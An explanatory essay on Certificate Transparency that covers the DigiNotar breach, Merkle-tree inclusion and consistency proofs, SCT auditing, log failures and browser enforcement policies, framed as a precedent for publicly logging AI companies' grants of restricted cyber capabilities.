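# Certificate Transparency and the case for public logs of AI cyber access

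## Why websites depend on certificate authorities, and why their mistakes stayed hidden

Certificate Transparency is a system of public, append-only logs that record the digital certificates web browsers use to recognise genuine websites. Engineers at Google began designing it in 2011, after intruders had obtained false certificates for some of the best-known websites, and Chrome and Apple's Safari now refuse certificates without proof of logging. Anyone can use the logs to look up which certificates exist for a given name, which is especially useful to website owners. AI companies make a decision comparable to issuing a certificate when they give selected organisations hacking capabilities that they refuse to ordinary users, and the certificate logs are a working precedent for recording such decisions publicly.

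### What a certificate contains and how a browser checks it

When a browser opens an address that begins with "https", it sets up an encrypted connection using a protocol called Transport Layer Security (TLS). The website keeps a private key secret and sends the matching public key to every visitor. Only the holder of the private key can complete the connection. But a first-time visitor cannot tell whether the public key came from the website or from somebody on the network in between. In a man-in-the-middle attack, that person sends their own public key, reads everything and passes it along.

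A certificate is a small file that contains a site's domain name, its public key, a serial number, the certificate's start and expiry dates, the issuer's name, and the issuer's digital signature over all of these. The issuer is a certificate authority (CA), an organisation whose job is to check that whoever requests a certificate controls the domain name on it. Anyone with the CA's public key can verify the signature, and changing a single letter of the domain name makes the verification fail.

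The browser compares the name in the certificate with the address it is visiting, checks the dates, and verifies the signature. To verify the signature, it needs the CA's public key, which is in another certificate that a further CA may have signed. The chain has to end at a certificate already stored on the user's device, in a list called the root store. The certificates in this list are self-signed, so only the company that put them there vouches for them. According to *Certificate Root Stores* (2021), each company that maintains a root store sets its own standards for admitting and removing CAs, and the most popular root stores are those of Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla (the maker of Firefox).

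### Any authority can vouch for any name

This procedure does not check whether the CA that signed the certificate is the one the website's owner chose. According to *Do CAA, CT, and DANE Interlink in Certificate Deployments?* (2024), CAs "can create certificates for any name". Issuing a certificate against the rules, especially for a name whose owner never requested one, is called mis-issuance. It may result from a clerical error, a dishonest employee, government pressure or a break-in, and the browser accepts the certificate regardless.

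Many organisations have this power, and they are hard to count. *Operation Black Tulip*, an analysis by the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, put the number of CAs on a browser's list at about 600. *TrustBase* (2016) cites a count of more than 1,800 that could issue certificates for any website. Part of the difference probably comes from intermediates, which are authorities that a listed CA has vouched for. Browsers accept their certificates too, as *An Empirical Survey on the Early Adoption of DNS Certification Authority Authorization* (2018) explains, so more organisations can issue certificates than appear on the list.

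ENISA concluded that the whole system is only as secure as its weakest CA. If anything, it is less secure than that, because an attacker can succeed by breaking into any one of them. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 600 CAs independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious break-in in a given year. The chance of at least one break-in that year would be 1 − 0.999^600, or about 45%.

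A bank that gets its certificates from the best CA in the world is still exposed to the worst one, because browsers accept certificates from both. Engineers later added a partial remedy, the CAA record, in which a domain's owner lists the CAs allowed to issue certificates for it. The CA itself has to check this record before signing, so the record helps prevent honest mistakes but does not stop an intruder who controls the CA's machines.

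### DigiNotar, summer 2011

DigiNotar, a Dutch company founded in 1998 as a collaboration of notaries, sold website certificates and issued certificates for the Dutch government's electronic services. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the fullest account of its collapse, was written by investigators at the Dutch security firm Fox-IT. It dates the break-in to 17 June 2011, when an intruder got into DigiNotar's public web servers. The intruder then worked through the office network and on 1 July reached the CA servers, which had no direct connection to the internet. The intruder first tried to sign a certificate on 2 July and succeeded on 10 July.

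The investigators eventually identified 531 rogue certificates and warned that the list was incomplete. Fox-IT's interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach "Operation Black Tulip"* (Prins, 2011), lists the names on them, including Google, Skype, Facebook, Twitter, Microsoft's update service, the Tor anonymity network, the CIA, Mossad and MI6. Of the 531 certificates, 187 carried the names of other CAs.

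DigiNotar discovered the rogue certificates on 19 July, partly by luck. Staff had just repaired an automated routine test, which showed that the certificates issued did not match the back-office records. According to Prins, the company revoked 128 certificates at once, another 129 two days later and 75 more on 27 July. On 28 July it found evidence that somebody in Iran was checking whether rogue certificates still worked. At the end of the month its employees believed they had contained the incident. ENISA faults DigiNotar for not promptly telling customers or the authorities.

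They had missed the certificate that mattered. It was a wildcard certificate for google.com, valid for every subdomain and therefore for Gmail, and its serial number was missing from the CA's records. DigiNotar's signing software kept its logs on the same servers that the intruder controlled, and Hoogstraaten and colleagues found evidence of tampering. Suspicious entries could still hint at something, they concluded, but the absence of suspicious entries proved nothing. (Prins also has DigiNotar discovering and revoking a google.com certificate on 29 July. The final report dates the revocation of the abused one to 29 August, so this was either another of the 26 such certificates that the intruder made or a slip in the date.)

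On 4 August the attackers began to use the certificate on a mass scale. They most likely planted false entries in the servers that translate web addresses into network locations, which sent people in Iran who tried to reach Google to a machine the attackers controlled. That machine presented the DigiNotar certificate, and most browsers accepted it. Many browsers also asked DigiNotar's server whether the company had revoked the certificate. The server replied "good", the prescribed reply for a serial number it had no record of. It gave this reply 654,313 times, to 298,140 different network addresses, and about 95% of the requests came from Iran. The number of people affected is much less certain, since several users can share one address and some older browsers never sent the query. The attackers could probably read a victim's mail, take over the Google account and reset passwords at other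 services.

The interception ended because an Iranian Gmail user went to a Google help forum on 28 August and posted a warning that Chrome had shown him. Word reached DigiNotar through the German and Dutch governments' computer emergency teams, and the company revoked the certificate on the evening of 29 August. That was 50 days after the intruder had made it and 41 days after DigiNotar's staff had first seen rogue certificates on their own machines. Tehran Bureau's *Internet Security Attacks on Iran Google Users Went Undetected for 2 Months* (2011) described the accounts as vulnerable for nearly two months, which roughly matches the life of the certificate, though the mass interception lasted 25 days.

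The Dutch government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar on 3 September, and most of the remaining browser makers followed. A court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September. Nobody had a complete record of which certificates the intruder had signed, so, as ENISA explained, the only remedy was to remove DigiNotar from every browser, which also affected its legitimate Dutch customers. Comodo, a CA with roughly a quarter of the world market, had suffered a similar attack in March. ENISA noted that one could call a CA of that size too large to fail.

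### What audits and built-in keys could not show

DigiNotar had passed an independent audit every year against the European standard for CAs. Its latest certificate of compliance was dated 1 November 2010, less than eight months before the break-in. This came out in a thread on Mozilla's policy mailing list, *DigiNotar EV and Auditor Accountability*, which Schultze (2011) opened by asking how the auditors had got it so wrong.

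The *Independent Auditors' Report* of December 2008 gives an idea of what DigiNotar's auditors had been attesting to. In it, PricewaterhouseCoopers gave an opinion on management's assertion that the company's controls provided "reasonable assurance" that customers were properly verified and keys were protected. The auditors had tested a selection of transactions, and the one fault they described was a missing field in the certificates. They added that errors or fraud might go undetected and that their conclusions might not hold for later periods. In 2011 Prins found a guessable administrator password that opened every CA server, unpatched software on the public web servers, and no antivirus protection on the machines he investigated.

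The auditors had not necessarily done bad work. One participant in the thread pointed out that a CA with a badly built network might pass an honest audit if the standard did not cover the right things, or might have deceived its auditors. Nobody on the list could tell which had happened, because browser makers received only what Schultze called "a one-page pro-forma statement". He wanted the underlying documents published, but another participant, who had worked as an auditor, thought outsiders would learn nothing from them.

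The dispute hardly matters to a website owner. An auditor reviews a CA's procedures over a past period and gives an opinion to the companies that run root stores, but does not list the certificates the CA issued. Google could have read every CA's audit statements without learning that a stranger held a certificate for google.com.

Chrome caught the certificate because Google had made an exception for its own sites. ImperialViolet's *Public key pinning* (2011), a 4 May post on Google engineer Adam Langley's blog, announced that Chrome 13 would reject any certificate for most Google sites unless its chain contained one of a few approved public keys. The list covered Verisign, Equifax, GeoTrust and Google's own authority. DigiNotar was not on it, so Chrome showed a warning that the user could not click past. In *Diginotar broken arrow as a tour-de-force of PKI fail*, a message to a mailing list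 on web certificates, Palmer (2011) wrote that this check, known as pinning, had "uncovered this whole mess".

Pinning had worked, but only for Google's domains and only in Google's browser. Langley (2011), writing in the same thread, believed that no other browser did it. He called built-in pinning a "crappy, dangerous solution", tolerable in Chrome because Google could push out a correction quickly. Palmer wrote that other sites could get onto the list by emailing Langley. In *Public Key Pinning Extension for HTTP*, Evans (2013) later proposed letting every website declare its own keys, and conceded that the built-in list was effective but did not scale. The people under attack were also badly placed to benefit from pinning. Beneath Google's public notice about the incident, *An update on attempted man-in-the-middle attacks* (2011), readers complained that they could not download or update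 Chrome in Iran, and one blamed American export law.

Even in Chrome, the warning appeared on the visitor's screen, and Google heard about it only because visitors wrote in. Another reader of Google's notice had been using a Firefox add-on that flags changed certificates. For some weeks it had given him many warnings about Google sites, which he attributed to Google's servers using different certificates. This was a reasonable guess and may well have been right. Visitors can't tell from a certificate whether the site's owner requested it, and the owner, who could tell, doesn't see the certificate they were shown.

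Certificate Transparency was a response to this mismatch. Laurie's *Certificate Transparency*, an account of the system from inside Google, opens with DigiNotar, which had already known of its breach when the attack came to light. The technical specification, also titled *Certificate Transparency*, comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards. It states that the logs "do not themselves prevent misissue" but let the parties named in certificates detect it.

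An AI company that grants access to restricted cyber capabilities is in some ways like a CA. It vets applicants in private, and the people whose systems a grantee could attack depend on its decision without being able to see it. Could a public log help those people as it helped website owners, even though no single outsider can check an access grant the way Google could check a certificate for google.com?

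## How a public log proves that nothing was removed

DigiNotar's records could not be trusted after the break-in because the intruder controlled the machines that held them. A public log would have the same weakness if its readers had to trust the company running it. RFC 6962, Laurie's 2013 specification, therefore describes the logs as "untrusted". Any reader can catch an operator who deletes or alters an entry, using a check that takes a few hundred bytes of data. It has been harder to have someone check every promise an operator makes without exposing which websites people visit.

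### The path of one certificate

Suppose the owner of example.com orders a certificate, and the CA has checked that the applicant controls the domain. Browsers check for proof of logging inside the certificate, so the CA needs that proof before it signs, but a log cannot record a certificate that does not exist yet. The CA therefore first logs a precertificate, a signed draft that contains everything the final certificate will contain plus a "poison" extension, a field that makes browsers reject it. The CA is still accountable for the draft, because the specification treats a mis-issued precertificate as equal to a mis-issued certificate.

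The CA sends the precertificate to several logs, along with the chain of certificates that connects it to a root. Each log checks the signatures and refuses any chain that does not end at a root on its published list. Without that rule, anyone could flood the log with certificates they had made themselves. The log must also keep the whole chain, so that a CA cannot avoid blame by submitting only part of it. The log does not check whether the applicant was entitled to the name.

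Each log immediately returns an SCT, which contains the log's identifier, the time to the millisecond, and a signature over that time and the certificate's contents. The SCT is a promise that the log will add the entry to the public record within a fixed period, the maximum merge delay. This delay was 24 hours for every log that Chrome trusted in 2018, according to *How will Certificate Transparency Logs be Audited in Practice?* (agwa.name, 2018) by Andrew Ayer, who runs the monitoring service Cert Spotter.

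The CA copies the SCTs into the final certificate, signs it and delivers it to the owner, who installs it as usual. When a visitor connects, the browser checks the signature on each SCT against the public keys of the logs it recognises. Chrome and Apple decide how many SCTs a certificate needs and which logs count. The browser does not contact the logs, so the check adds no delay. Within the next 24 hours, each log adds the precertificate to its public list.

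An intruder has to log a false certificate to use it, because the browser refuses a certificate without SCTs. Once it is logged, the domain's owner can find it in the public record within a day. The certificate works before the log merges it, when the public can't see it yet, but this period lasts no longer than the merge delay if the log is working properly.

### One hash for eight certificates

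A log is a long list that few readers want to download in full, so logs condense it with SHA-256, a hash function that turns any data into a 32-byte value. Changing one bit of the data produces an unrelated value, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that produce the same value.

The log arranges its hashes in a Merkle tree, which takes its name from the cryptographer Ralph Merkle. Two rules define it, where || means joining pieces of data end to end:

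```
leaf hash of entry d   =  SHA-256(0x00 || d)
hash of a pair         =  SHA-256(0x01 || left hash || right hash)
```

The entry d consists of the certificate's contents and the timestamp from its SCT. The log hashes each entry, then hashes the results in neighbouring pairs, then pairs those, until a single value remains, the root. For eight entries, d0 to d7, the tree looks like this:

```
                     ROOT8
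                 /          \
           N0123              N4567
          /     \            /     \
       N01      N23       N45      N67
      /  \     /  \      /  \     /  \
     L0  L1   L2  L3    L4  L5   L6  L7
```

The prefixes 0x00 and 0x01 matter because without them, somebody could pass off the 64 bytes formed by L4 and L5 as an entry. Hashing those bytes would give N45, which is in the tree, so the log would seem to contain an entry that nobody had submitted.

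If the number of entries is not a power of two, the left branch takes the largest power of two below the total, so a seven-entry log splits into four and three. Anyone with the same entries in the same order therefore computes the same root. At intervals the log signs the root together with the number of entries and the time, and this signed tree head commits the log to every entry and its position.

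Suppose the owner of example.com has the entry d5 and the signed tree head for size eight, and wants to know whether d5 is really in the log. The log supplies three hashes: L4, N67 and N0123. The owner then works upwards:

1. Hash d5 to get L5.
2. Combine L4 and L5 to get N45.
3. Combine N45 and N67 to get N4567.
4. Combine N0123 and N4567 to get a root, and compare it with the signed one.

A match proves that the entry is in the log, and the owner does not need to see the other seven entries. To fake the proof, the operator would have to find values that combine with an absent entry to produce the published root, which would require breaking SHA-256.

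A consistency proof shows whether earlier entries have been deleted or changed. Suppose the owner saved a tree head yesterday, when the log held four entries and its root was N0123. Today the log has eight entries, and the owner wants to know whether the first four are still there. The log supplies one hash, N4567. The owner combines yesterday's root with N4567 and compares the result with today's root. If they match, yesterday's entire tree is the left half of today's. If the operator had removed d2 or changed one letter of it, the left half would have a different hash, and no choice of right half could make the roots match.

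Growth from four entries to eight is easy to check because the old root is a single node in the new tree. For growth from six entries to eight, the log must supply N45, N67 and N0123. The owner combines N0123 with N45 to rebuild the old six-entry root, then uses the same two hashes with N67 to rebuild the new one. Since both roots depend on those two hashes, the operator cannot use one history for the old tree head and a different one for the new.

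Doubling the log adds only one hash to an inclusion proof. A billion is just under 2^30, so proving that one certificate is among a billion takes 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. A consistency proof for a log of that size needs at most 31 hashes. A full copy would take up about a terabyte, assuming a kilobyte per certificate.

### Two trees under one name

Monitors run these checks continuously. They fetch the latest tree head, verify its signature, download the new entries, recompute the root and compare it with the signed one. Google's monitor, Monologue, checks availability, inclusion and consistency partly in near real time, according to *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025). Chrome's security engineers take turns handling its alerts and aim to respond within 24 hours.

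All of these checks can succeed while the operator is cheating. In a split view, the operator keeps two trees that agree up to some point and then diverge, showing monitors the clean one and a victim the one that contains a false certificate. Both trees grow properly and yield valid proofs, so the monitors and the victim can detect the split only by comparing tree heads. Two heads for the same tree size with different roots would be evidence that the operator could not disown, because both carry the log's signature.

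Laurie wanted every client to make such comparisons through "gossip", in which everyone who uses the logs exchanges tree heads. On that basis, the specification states that a split view "will be promptly and publicly detectable". But it left the mechanism to a separate document and listed gossip protocols among possible future changes.

Gossip can reveal which sites a person visits. If a log signs a new tree head after every certificate, a browser that asks about a particular head has probably just visited the site whose certificate came right before it. The 2018 post on agwa.name describes a way to avoid this. A draft on gossip counted a tree head as fresh for 14 days, and the planned second version of the specification would limit how often a log could sign one. At one an hour, each log would have 336 fresh heads, so asking about one would reveal almost nothing. The second version was published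 as IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), but Apple's log programme still asks for logs that follow the first version, RFC 6962, or a newer design that stores the log as static files.

Chrome's approach was more centralised. By 2018, Google's servers were fetching tree heads, checking that each was consistent with the last, and sending them to browsers with Chrome's updates. According to the post, this arguably did not reduce security, because Chrome's users already trust Google for the browser itself. In its log policy, Google also promises to test that logs are "consistent from every point of view". Those tests cover only the views Google can see, and a victim on a hostile network may see a different one.

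An operator could deceive one person without a second tree. Browsers check the signature on an SCT but don't request a tree head, so the operator could sign an SCT and leave the certificate out of the log. The attacker would need both a false certificate and cooperating or compromised logs, which is much more than DigiNotar's intruder needed. But somebody still has to check that log operators add the certificates they promised to add when they signed the SCTs.

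### Auditing SCTs without collecting browsing histories

Having the browser ask the log for an inclusion proof for each SCT it receives would not work, for several reasons listed on agwa.name. Logs could not handle the load. An entry may take up to 24 hours to appear in the tree, so the browser would have to remember the SCT and ask later, and an attacker could flood its memory with genuine SCTs until it discarded the false one. Each SCT also belongs to a certificate with a domain name in it, so the log's operator would learn every site the user visits. This privacy problem has had the most influence on later designs.

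For years Chrome avoided the question by requiring one SCT from a log that Google ran. According to *Chrome Removes “One Google Log” Requirement from Its CT Policy* (Ristić, 2022), Google began auditing SCTs in March 2021 and dropped the requirement from April 2022. Auditing first covered users who had opted into Enhanced Safe Browsing, Chrome's strictest protection against dangerous sites. In June 2021, Chrome engineer DeBlasio proposed in *Chrome's next stage of SCT auditing* to extend it to everyone who had not turned Safe Browsing off.

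Chrome's engineers describe the present scheme in two mailing-list threads, *How does the certificate transparency check in Chrome work?*, which Wang began in 2022, and *Questions about SCT Auditing in Chrome*, which Lehmkuhl began in 2024. Under default settings, Chrome samples about one connection in 10,000 and picks one SCT from the site's certificate. It skips the SCT if it appears on a list of up to 1,024 popular SCTs stored in Chrome. Otherwise, Chrome looks the SCT up with Google using a partial hash, which many certificates share, so that Google cannot tell which of them the visitor saw. If Google has no record of the SCT but should, Chrome uploads the certificate, its SCTs and the site's name. Each copy of Chrome sends at most three such reports in its lifetime. For Enhanced Safe Browsing users, Chrome skips the partial hash and uploads the certificate for every sampled connection.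 It does not audit SCTs for users who have turned Safe Browsing off.

Lehmkuhl, a doctoral student at MIT, found a flaw in the privacy analysis. Chrome's team had counted how many certificates share a partial hash without considering how unevenly people visit websites. In one study, more than 95% of page loads went to the million most popular domains. He calculated that this narrows the plausible candidates to two with high probability. DeBlasio called this an oversight but said he was not going to "lose much sleep" over it, since queries are rare, carry no login details, and still leave the user some deniability.

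More damagingly, he admitted that the auditor "isn't an effective tool against a targeted attack", although it works for catching logs that misbehave by accident. Suppose an attacker uses a certificate whose SCTs are all false, and each victim's browser has a 1 in 10,000 chance of sampling it. With 20 victims, the chance that even one browser audits the certificate is about 0.2%. At the scale of DigiNotar, with 298,140 addresses, one would expect about 30 audits. The scheme would therefore probably detect mass interception but miss an attack on a handful of dissidents. Even the estimate of 30 is generous, because an attacker who controls the victim's connection may also be able to block the query to Google. Tom Ritter raised a version of this problem in the 2021 thread when he asked why Chrome would not retry after an error.

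Lehmkuhl suggested sampling visits to the least popular sites at one in 2,500 and keeping the current rate for the rest. This would raise the total cost by about 15% and cover the least popular sites four times as well. Protecting individuals would take something stronger, such as private information retrieval, which lets someone look up a record without the database's owner learning which one. Heimberger calls this the natural solution in *SCT Auditing*, which came out of an internship at Cloudflare. DeBlasio would like to see it too, but thinks it would add little unless it could detect a single false certificate with high probability.

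### How logs have failed

Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* counts 23 cases from 2016 to 2025 in which a log failed to meet its commitments. In 16 of them, the log could not continue.

| What went wrong | Failures | Fatal |
|---|---|---|
| SCT signed, entry never added | 6 | 6 |
| Entry added after the merge delay | 5 | 0 |
| Outage of several days | 5 | 3 |
| Inconsistent tree heads | 4 | 4 |
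| Lost data | 1 | 1 |
| Inconsistent entry | 1 | 1 |
| Compromised private key | 1 | 1 |

From outside, the inconsistent tree heads look the same as a split view would, but most had mundane causes. In 2016 an operator reused a log's signing key for a test log. In 2017 another mishandled a recovery, and in 2020 an operator connected a test log to a live log's storage.

The best-documented failure is that of Yeti 2022, a log run by the CA DigiCert. At 01:02 UTC on 30 June 2021, Cert Spotter raised an alert because the root it had calculated from the log's first 65,569,149 entries did not match the root DigiCert had signed. *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (agwa.name, 2021) recounts how Ayer traced the problem to entry 65,562,066. He flipped the bits of the entry's correct hash one at a time until he got a value that was in the tree. A single bit had changed before DigiCert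 signed the root, probably because of a hardware fault or a cosmic ray.

DigiCert could not repair the error. Altering the entry to match the wrong hash would mean finding data that produces a chosen SHA-256 value, and correcting the hash would contradict a tree head that was already public. O'Brien (2021), in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome*, saw no evidence that DigiCert was to blame but retired the log from 21 July. Certificates with its SCTs embedded still worked, because Chrome accepts older SCTs from a retired log if the certificate also has one from a log still in service. The incident is good evidence that the tree works, since an outsider with no access to DigiCert's machines found a single wrong bit among 65 million entries, though some commentators found it alarming that one bit could end a log.

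Sabre 2025h1, run by the CA Sectigo, failed less severely. In October 2024 it fell behind and was adding entries about 28 hours after promising to include them. Ayer (2024), in *Sabre 2025h1 MMD violation*, reported this to the operator and the policy list, and DeBlasio replied that Chrome had also seen it, through both SCT auditing and its ordinary monitoring. Sectigo blocked new submissions that afternoon and reopened the log two days later. It then admitted that Ayer's email had been its first warning. Its systems had recorded the growing delay but had not effectively alerted anyone. The log stayed in service and continued to have problems. By 2025 Sectigo was limiting submissions, which Katerbarg (2025), in *Sabre2025h1 MMD violations*, called "the lesser of two evils".

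Ayer attributes none of the 23 failures to an operator trying to deceive anyone, although he marks four causes as unknown and one as a security compromise. This is reassuring about large-scale cheating but shows very little about small, targeted cheating, which by DeBlasio's own account the auditing would probably miss.

### Static logs and Merkle Tree Certificates

Ayer attributes six of the failures, and probably the four unexplained ones, to the gap between signing an SCT and adding the entry. A busy log can sign SCTs faster than it can add the entries, or lose some entries before adding them. He recommends that logs return no SCT until they have signed and stored a tree head that covers the entry. An overloaded log would then slow down instead of failing to add entries it had promised to include.

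Newer logs come close to this. They follow a design called static-ct-api, which stores the tree as fixed, numbered files called tiles, so that ordinary file storage can replace a database. Their SCTs include the entry's position in the list, so the log must assign the position before it signs. Apple allows these logs a merge delay of one minute, against 24 hours for logs built to RFC 6962. DeBlasio's *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs* (2025) announced that Chrome would accept them, and one participant asked whether the design implied a delay of zero. For a domain owner, the shorter delay cuts the time a false certificate can work unseen from a day to a minute, provided that somebody reads the log that often.

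The change has been quick. At first Chrome still required one SCT from an older log, partly in case the new software failed everywhere at once. By November 2025 it had accepted static logs from three operators. *Discussion: removal of one-6962-log requirement* (DeBlasio, 2025) proposed dropping the requirement, no earlier than mid-March 2026. Let's Encrypt announced in *Upcoming Let’s Encrypt CT Log Changes* that it would shut down the last of its older logs, named Oak, after February 2026, leaving its static logs, Sycamore and Willow.

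Operators routinely shut down logs. Each log covers certificates that expire within a set period, and the operator can switch it off once that period has passed. Valsorda shut down a static log in January 2026 and published its archive as a torrent, a file that volunteers share among themselves (*Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2*, 2026). Anyone who kept a signed tree head can check such an archive against it. If nobody keeps a copy of the log, the proofs can't be used, so a public record lasts only as long as people choose to store it.

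A proposed next step, Merkle Tree Certificates, would build the log into the certificate. Signatures that can withstand quantum computers are much larger than today's, and a certificate with SCTs carries several of them. With the new design, one signature over a root can cover every certificate beneath it, and each certificate needs only a short inclusion proof. *PKI, Logs, And Tree Signatures (plants) Internet Drafts* lists the proposal, by Benjamin, O'Brien and three others, with the claim that its security is comparable to that of ordinary certificates and Certificate Transparency combined.

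The proposal, *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin et al., 2026), is still a draft and was revised in May 2026. Under the schedule in Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026), operators of existing logs would join in the first quarter of 2027 and new root store requirements would follow in the third. Feisty Duck's *Web PKI Reimagined with Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026) describes the core design as settled and predicts that validating it with Cloudflare will take up the rest of 2026.

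### What an entry shows

Verified proofs show that a certificate is at a particular position in the log, and that every entry covered by an earlier tree head is still there in the same order. An entry's timestamp is weaker evidence because it is the operator's claim. But anyone who saved a tree head last March can show that every entry it covers existed by then.

These proofs don't show that a certificate is legitimate. If DigiNotar's intruder had submitted the google.com certificate to a log, the log would have accepted it, because the certificate's signatures led to a root that browsers trusted. The certificate would then have had valid SCTs and a valid inclusion proof. Laurie warns that an SCT doesn't guarantee against mis-issuance, because the domain's owner may never have checked the logs or the CA may have refused to revoke the certificate. But Google could have found the certificate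 on a public list within a day instead of seven weeks later.

The proofs also cover only what someone submits to the log. The DigiNotar intruder would have had good reason to keep the google.com certificate out of the logs, and in 2011 no browser would have rejected it for being unlogged.

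## How Chrome and Apple made logging a condition of trust

Until 2018 a CA could keep most of its certificates out of the logs without losing anything. Logging took work and exposed the CA's mistakes, and it mainly benefited domain owners, many of whom were customers of other CAs. DigiCert (2026) recalls that some customers also asked for certificates to be kept out of the logs because they wanted the domain names to stay secret for branding, privacy or network security. Hicks (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of log-based transparency systems, observes that companies are extremely reluctant to disclose anything they can call commercially confidential unless compelled.

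Google logged some of the missing certificates itself. In 2018 Doug Beattie of GlobalSign, a CA, said on Chrome's policy list that Google was good at finding certificates in use on the web and adding them to logs. But a search of public websites finds only the certificates that those sites serve to every visitor, whereas DigiNotar's google.com certificate was on a machine to which the attackers had diverted people in Iran.

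Voluntary logging would have failed against that attack even if every CA had taken part, because the intruder could have skipped the log. Only browsers could prevent that, by rejecting unlogged certificates.

### From a lost badge to a blocked page

Chrome first required proof of logging on 1 January 2015, for extended-validation (EV) certificates. For these, a CA checks the applicant's legal identity as well as control of the domain, and browsers displayed sites that had them more prominently. According to the documentation of Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, an unlogged EV certificate lost this status, but visitors saw no warning. The rule gave CAs a commercial reason to log a premium product, but it did not stop attackers, who could use ordinary certificates. In June 2016, Chrome also began rejecting unlogged new certificates from one CA, Symantec, as a penalty.

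On 24 October 2016 the Chrome team announced that it wanted to require logging for every new public certificate by October 2017. In *Certificate Transparency in Chrome*, Sleevi (2017) moved the date to April 2018. Between the two announcements, 55 people attended a two-day meeting, among them CAs, log operators, browser makers, academics and staff who worked on the US government's certificate system. Sleevi hoped the extra six months would let other browsers add support, lead to sturdier logs and give companies better controls over their own certificates.

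*Certificate Transparency Enforcement in Google Chrome* (O'Brien, 2018) announced that if a certificate issued after 30 April 2018 lacked proof of logging, Chrome would show a full-page warning instead of the site. Chrome would also refuse to load images and other resources from that site on other pages. Google then sent the notice to every CA in a shared industry database. According to The SSL Store's *Just Kidding* (2018), the blocking did not begin until Chrome 68 in July.

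Chrome exempted older certificates so that the rule would not break sites whose owners had done nothing wrong. This left a gap, because the CA writes the start date into each certificate. A dishonest CA, or an intruder in control of one, could have backdated a false certificate to April to avoid the rule. The gap closed as the old certificates expired.

The deadline also exposed a fault in GlobalSign's software. Beattie replied to O'Brien's notice that some of GlobalSign's SCTs were invalid. The software had sometimes listed the domain names or other fields in a different order in the final certificate than in the precertificate, so the signatures no longer matched. Sleevi replied that a supplier of CA software had asked Chrome about the same problem. If nobody had noticed the fault before the summer, GlobalSign's customers would have learned of it when Chrome blocked their sites.

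Apple also started with EV certificates. In iOS 11 and macOS 10.13, it withheld the EV indicator from unlogged EV certificates, though some of Apple's own services refused to connect without the indicator (Basile, 2019, *Continued Operation of Logs with Planned Turn Down Dates*). It extended the requirement to all public certificates issued from 15 October 2018. DigiCert (2018) noted that Apple took its first list of approved logs from Chrome. Ristić (2021) points out in *Certificate Transparency Policies Diverge After Apple's Update* that Chrome's market share had already made logging effectively compulsory. But Apple widened the check beyond the browser to many apps and software libraries on its devices.

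Firefox took much longer to require logging. Keeler (2025) announced in *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms* that enforcement began with version 135, in February 2025. Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q4* (2026) adds that Firefox on Android followed with version 145, though it gives the desktop version as 136. For more than six years, an attacker with an unlogged certificate could still have deceived Firefox users. The delay probably made Mozilla's switch easier, since CAs were already embedding SCTs for Chrome and Apple. Android now has its own policy, which applies only in apps that enforce it.

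### The present rule, applied to one certificate

Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* sets three conditions for a certificate with embedded SCTs:

1. At least one SCT comes from a log that Chrome currently accepts.
2. A certificate valid for up to 180 days has SCTs from at least two different logs, and a longer-lived one from at least three. A log that Chrome has since retired still counts if it signed the SCT before its retirement.
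3. At least two of those SCTs come from logs with different operators.

The other gatekeepers, meaning the companies whose acceptance CAs and log operators need, have settled on nearly the same rule:

| | SCTs, up to 180 days / longer | Operators | Enforcement stops after | List of logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2 / 3 | at least 2 | 70 days without a fresh list | Google's |
| Apple | 2 / 3 | at least 2 | 60 days | Apple's |
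| Firefox | 2 / 3 | at least 2 | 10 weeks | derived from Chrome's |
| Android | 2 / 3 | at least 2 | 70 days | Google's, on Chrome's criteria |

Apple limits how many SCTs from one operator count towards its requirement, so a single operator can't supply all of them. The limit is one when two SCTs are required and two when three are required (Wilson, 2021, *Apple's Next CT Policy Update*).

Suppose the owner of example.com has a certificate that runs for 90 days from 1 October. It contains two SCTs dated 1 October, one from log A and one from log B, which different companies run. On 10 November Google retires log B. A visitor arrives on 20 November with a copy of Chrome whose log list is two days old. Chrome checks the certificate as follows:

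1. The list is less than 70 days old, so Chrome enforces the rule.
2. The CA's root is in Chrome's default root store, so the rule applies to this certificate.
3. Both SCT signatures match the public keys on the list.
4. The lifetime is 90 days, so the certificate needs SCTs from two logs.
5. Log B signed its SCT 40 days before its retirement, so both SCTs count.
6. Log A is still in service, which satisfies the condition about current logs.
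7. The operators are different, and the page loads.

If Google retired log A too, Chrome would block the site until the owner got a new certificate, even though neither the owner nor the CA had made a mistake. CAs can guard against this by embedding a spare SCT, since extra ones never make a certificate invalid. If one company ran both logs, Chrome would reject the certificate from its first day.

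A website can also send SCTs separately while setting up the connection, in which case Chrome requires two from current logs with different operators, and SCTs from retired logs don't count. Sites could once attach SCTs to a statement from their CA that the certificate was still valid. Chrome 148 ended that option in May 2026, when fewer than one in ten million connections used it (DeBlasio 2026, *Change to Chrome's CT policy*).

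In April 2021, Apple began requiring a third SCT for certificates valid for more than 180 days, and Ristić found GoDaddy still issuing them with two. GlobalSign had apparently read "180 days" as six calendar months, which can be a few days longer, although Apple had defined a day as 86,400 seconds. According to Feisty Duck's *Certificate Lifetimes to Shrink to Just Forty-Seven Days*, the maximum lifetime was due to fall from 398 to 200 days in March 2026, then to 100, and to 47 by March 2029. Once the limit reaches 100 days, no new certificate will need a third SCT.

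The 70-day limit is more important for security. Google publishes a new log list every day, and a copy of Chrome that has not received one for 70 days stops enforcing the rule. Without this limit, an old copy would reject good certificates because its list lacked the newest logs. Apple has a similar limit but did not describe it in its published policy. Bailey Basile of Apple gave the figure as 60 days on Chrome's policy list, in reply to Tong (2026), *Question Regarding CT Log List Validity in Apple's CT Policy*.

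People whose software can't update lose this protection. Iranian Chrome users complained in 2011 that they couldn't update, and under today's rules their browsers would accept an unlogged certificate after ten weeks without an update. An attacker who controls a network may be able to block updates.

### How Chrome and Apple judge the logs

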